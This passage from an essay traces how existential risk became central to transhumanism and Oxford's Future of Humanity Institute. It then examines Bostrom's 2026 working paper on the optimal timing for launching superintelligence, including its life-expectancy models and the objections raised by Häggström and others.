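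In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to the movement, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller complained that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat, when it can also be an opportunity. He thinks that a disaster killing much of humanity is much more likely than one killing everybody, and that the survivors could pursue ideals that ordinary politics would have blocked. His model is Herman Kahn, who analysed nuclear war for the RAND Corporation. Fuller suggests that the internet arose partly from preparations for a nuclear attack. He recommends imagining that some catastrophes have already happened and redesigning the world so that people could carry on.

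This is sensible advice about disasters that leave survivors, and following it might keep some of them from getting worse. But Bostrom had excluded disasters from which humanity can recover, so all that Fuller's examples show about existential risks is that they may be less likely than Bostrom believed.

Fuller also says that Bostrom refuses to consider whether a human mind might live outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is mistaken, since Bostrom had discussed uploading for years and defined existential risk in terms of intelligent life. Fuller's objection to the sharp line between humans and superintelligent machines is better. If people gradually merge with their machines, he suggests, the picture of a separate intelligence that destroys them may be too simple. He adds that people tend to adjust their values to the world they get, so later generations might approve of a change that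 people today would call a disaster. He concedes that those who did not survive the change, or who formed their values before it, might disagree. These changing values are a difficulty for Bostrom, who has to judge some posthuman futures as failures even if the posthumans living in them are content.

The best evidence about the movement as a whole is *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which Doug Baily, Anders Sandberg and colleagues, including More and Bostrom, first wrote in 1998. Bostrom (1998) announced it on a mailing list as the version that "will have to do for now". *The Transhumanist Declaration* said it would be tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies, but also if technophobia and unnecessary bans kept the benefits from arriving.

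In March 2009, the board of Humanity+ adopted a new text. It dropped the warning about technophobia, and its fifth point, using Bostrom's term, named "reduction of existential risks" among the "urgent priorities" that should receive heavy funding. In eleven years the movement had gone from regretting the possibility of extinction to asking for money to prevent it. But the same sentence also lists preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving foresight and wisdom. Existential risk comes first in the list but is not ranked above the rest. Adopting the sentence did not commit anyone to spending their time differently.

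Other evidence suggests that a minority cared about risk much more than the rest. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, written in 2005 when the association had about 3,000 members, Bostrom called existential risk "a central preoccupation for some transhumanists" and named the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself. In a later declaration, which appears in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?*, transhumanists on the political left proposed to "join with movements working to reduce existential risks", as if this were mainly other people's work. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, a discussion of a book by the transhumanist Stefan Sorgner, the philosopher Sven Nyholm still felt a need to make Bostrom's basic point that transhumanists should concern themselves with existential risks and not only with the benefits of technology.

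### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom had more control over priorities at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist, funded it. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and then made his case to the university's development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years.

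It is unclear how far the argument about existential risk led to the institute's founding. According to a story its staff told, Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at a dinner for donors and greatly impressed him. But Ough found that Bostrom could no longer recall which dinner happened when, and Bostrom stressed that there was no single turning point. Martin also had his own ideas about the future. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Martin regarded this as a "make or break century".

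The institute's first website, in October 2005, said it aimed to evaluate humanity's long-term prospects and to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition". The first aim could easily include extinction, but the second sounds more like a programme on enhancement, so it is unclear from the website which was the priority. Bostrom's work on risk probably helped to interest Martin, but there is no good evidence that it would have been enough without Savulescu's tip, the shared interest in enhancement and the fact that Martin was already looking for projects of this kind.

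The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The institute worked with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics to study the enhancement of cognitive abilities such as memory. In one paper from this period, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the "reversal test". Under this test, people who think it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If they reject both changes, they should explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, their objection may only reflect a preference for the status quo.

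Enhancement suited both the researchers' interests and their funders. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize, and says the researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. So the early emphasis on enhancement shows only that Bostrom could not yet organize an institute around his view of what mattered most, not that he had dropped that view.

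The Future of Humanity Institute's work on catastrophes also grew. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. The institute held a conference on the subject the same year. Yudkowsky spoke there, but artificial intelligence was only one of several topics. In 2007 the institute had also held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the technology needed for uploading. Uploading interested transhumanists as a possible escape from death.

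By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was ending. Sandberg explains that scholars had settled into fixed positions, and that the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. "Transhumanist Values" had not made this comparison. The researchers could accept that enhancement was necessary for the future they wanted and still conclude that more work on its ethics would make little difference. Bostrom had partly anticipated this conclusion in the FAQ, where he predicted that inheritable genetic enhancement would need at least forty or fifty years to have a large effect and that faster methods would probably overtake it.

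Sandberg was an insider writing in hindsight, and the change may have been less deliberate than his explanation suggests. Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about artificial intelligence. Over the next two years it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to study how to make AI systems safe. Some work on enhancement continued, including a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability.

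Later donations made it easier for the institute to concentrate on risk. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak the institute had about forty staff, and its largest team worked on the governance of artificial intelligence.

Some of the institute's allies came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Gleiberman, a critic of the movement, traces its interest in emerging technology to an online circle around Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists. The link is real, but Ord, who helped found effective altruism and worked at the institute, had a different starting point. Ough says Ord's life changed when he read Peter Singer's argument that people should give money to save distant children as readily as they would rescue a child drowning in front of them. People could now reach Bostrom's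 conclusion about existential risk without sharing his hopes for posthumanity.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom said the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

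## When the aim is to save people alive today

The case for putting safety ahead of speed is weakest when the aim is to benefit people already alive. Most of them have only a few decades left, so a delay that would hardly matter to a galactic civilization could make them miss everything transhumanists hope for. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom observed that people might want a posthuman world to include as many people now living as possible. If so, a world that arrived after nearly all of them had died would count as a "shriek", his term for a posthuman future with little of what was desirable. Even a smooth transition eighty years away would then be a "major existential risk", unless life extension or cryonics saved enough people first. He left open whether to judge the future by what is good for people now alive.

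That choice greatly affects what maxipok recommends. Bostrom designed the rule to put safety first, and it favoured a safer transition in a hundred years over a riskier one in fifty. But if arriving too late for the present generation counts as a disaster, the slower policy is almost certain to fail, and maxipok gives a reason to move faster.

### The second half of the 2003 argument

The second half of Bostrom's 2003 paper concerns utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. He first supposes that nobody now alive has a real chance of living long enough to share in the resources of space. Sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people. He considers this comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is a major concern but not a dominant one. People with this view should then work on whichever problem lets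 them do the most good.

He then questions the supposition. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so he thinks it is overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that machine intelligence or life extension will advance far enough within people's lifetimes. It is harder to say how much a share of the cosmos would be worth to one person. Extra wealth does little for people who are already rich (Bostrom's example is Bill Gates), but advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and further gains in these may not lose value in the same way. For example, a 1% chance of living a billion years amounts to 10 million expected years, far more than the ordinary 40.

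Extinction is much worse for people alive today if it also takes away their chance of this larger benefit. But dying of old age takes away the same chance, so the higher stakes strengthen the case for speed as well as for safety. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the two. He did not say in 2003 how much delay a given gain in safety would justify.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

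Bostrom (2026) makes that calculation for superintelligence in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only people who already exist and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the odds, how quickly the disease is progressing and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

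His simplest model leaves out the timing and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

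(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out risk aversion and the option of waiting for better odds.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

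Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone and that 2.5% of people die each year, the rate Bostrom uses to represent 40 remaining years. Launching now gives each person 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years. If the launch is delayed a year, only about 97.5% of people will live to benefit. To give each person the same expected years, counting the year before launch, the chance of success must rise to about 92.2%. The delay therefore increases expected years only if it cuts the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

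At this rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five and a half months, compared with 10 million years on the total view in the 2003 paper. A year's delay takes almost nothing from a civilization that lasts a billion years, but one in forty of the people alive today would die during that year.

But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of roughly eight billion. Bostrom treats everyone as equally likely to die in any given year, but most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the delay in the illustration needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. The two moral views still differ greatly, but on the person-affecting view a short delay is much easier to justify than in Bostrom's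 models.

### How long to wait

In the basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting increases life expectancy for as long as the remaining risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007) and *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. This rule, a rearrangement of the formula in Bostrom's appendix, gives the following waits.

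| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high. Even then, fast progress on safety soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and very slow progress may reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the wait.

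The best launch date in the model can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date comes after 8.8 years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die. By then, about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died, and waiting longer would lose more expected years of life than it would gain.

When Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the best wait grows from 8.8 years to about 15. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to just under 6 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner. If he then adds moderate risk aversion, so that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, the wait grows to about 9 years.

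The basic result depends mainly on whether superintelligence would cure ageing, and surprisingly little on how many centuries people would live afterwards. Some readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but if success abolished death entirely, the wait would fall only from 8.8 years to 8.2. If success added just 20 years of life, the wait would grow to about 30 years.

The case for hurrying to build superintelligence would be much weaker if ageing could be treated without it. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence only after 50 years of safety research, since most people could expect to survive the wait. Life extension, which he had left off his 2002 list of technologies to pursue vigorously, would then make it easier to put safety first. Cryonics could do the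 same if it works, although he does not discuss it in the 2026 paper. When readers pointed out the omission, he agreed that progress in either field would lengthen the optimal wait, and said he thought people would be more willing to use longevity medicine than cryonics. He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so a transhumanist cannot use his models to decide whether to work on ageing directly or rely on superintelligence.

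### Moving quickly, then pausing

Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on it. Once they have the real system, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

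If he is right, a month of delay is worth most just after the system becomes available. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up the earlier work so that the productive period begins sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom chose the size of this windfall, and nobody has measured it. If the important safety problems need years of theoretical work, hurrying to the final stage would leave less time for it. The advice also assumes that somebody will be able and willing to stop. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months.

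Safety tests would let the length of the pause depend on what researchers discover. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. The probability of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They improve the expected outcome by permitting an early launch after repeated passes and a longer delay after failures. That benefit disappears if the people in charge launch regardless of the results.

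Bostrom also describes many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move into secret or military programmes, and better computer hardware might make progress more sudden when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an apparatus that leads towards totalitarianism. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which would probably have been a crunch in his 2002 terms. He mentions few benefits beyond the delay itself, such as more money for safety work. These risks are plausible, but he assigns them no probabilities and leaves them out of his calculations.

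### Who should prefer an earlier date

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who expects to live five more years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live sixty more does best with a launch in about 15 years. Both results come from changing the death rate in the basic model. People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

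Bostrom notes that many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would usually make the best date earlier. An exception is the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, the young have the most to lose, and the best date is much later. Bostrom answers that extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he expects a successful superintelligence to relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people often want to live longer even in poor conditions, so this is reasonable evidence against the idea of a full life, but it does not show how large a risk they would accept on behalf of their grandchildren. Bostrom suggests that such concerns roughly cancel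 out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

### What the critics say

The paper shocked some of Bostrom's admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI but calls the argument for rushing ahead "abhorrent". He was struck that a philosopher known for defending the interests of future generations had left them out. Bostrom says he is adopting the person-affecting view and leaving the total view for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can reply that he only worked out the implications of one moral view. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when superintelligence might kill everyone before the analysis based on the total view appears.

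Online critics similarly complained that Bostrom often drops the condition "if you hold this view" and writes as if he were drawing a general conclusion, most obviously in the surgery analogy. He replied that the title restricts the paper to existing people, and that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or complete. He said it could be one part of a more complicated ethics, so it is worth knowing what follows from it. He also admitted that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

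This is a good defence of doing the calculation. Bostrom also states in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice, and readers will remember it more easily than the qualifications. Bostrom could have reduced this problem by putting the corresponding result for the total view next to that advice, even as a rough estimate.

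Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a related objection online by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He added that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. One patient can refuse an operation without affecting other patients, but a failed launch would kill even the people who had refused.

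Häggström notes that the models sometimes favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research achieves almost nothing, so that waiting brings people closer to death without improving their chances. His objection about preferences is stronger because it also applies at ordinary levels of risk.

Bostrom argued online that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But even a modest concern for the future can change how long people should wait. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could then wait nearly 22 years instead of 8.8, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

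Another reader noticed that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the chance of extinction is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal lives. Both points help explain why the lottery seems so bad, but they don't make the risk of extinction more attractive.

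Readers also complained that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the superintelligence, and that they assume everyone would receive the longer life. If only half of humanity received it, the gain would be much smaller and the best launch date would be later. Unequal access is a serious problem for an argument based on the good of everyone alive, especially since Bostrom says the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

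### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

Bostrom discussed the paper with Steven Levy in a May 2026 *WIRED* interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*. Levy objected that extinction would also prevent anyone else from being born. Bostrom said he had "obviously been very concerned with that", but that in this paper he was "looking at a different question", which was what would be best for people alive now. He called himself a "fretful optimist" and said he had been irked by opponents of AI who accuse its builders of planning to kill them and their children. He told Levy "you might be right" to doubt that governments would share the wealth from AI with everyone.

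Other reports make his position sound firmer. The description of a podcast episode from the same month, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), says he believes "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". The producers' wording omits the restriction to people now alive. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported that advanced AI might eventually make a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years possible. The paper assumes that successful medicine would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and its models provide no evidence that this will happen.

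Bostrom has mainly changed the question he asks. In 2002 he already wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, and in 2003 he concluded that speed matters on the person-affecting view. He has not withdrawn his argument about the total view, and a note in the 2026 paper cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view. But his emphasis has clearly changed, because his most detailed work on timing now uses the moral view that most favours speed. He planned to analyse the total view in the same paper but set that part aside because the text was growing too long, and he has said he might never finish it.
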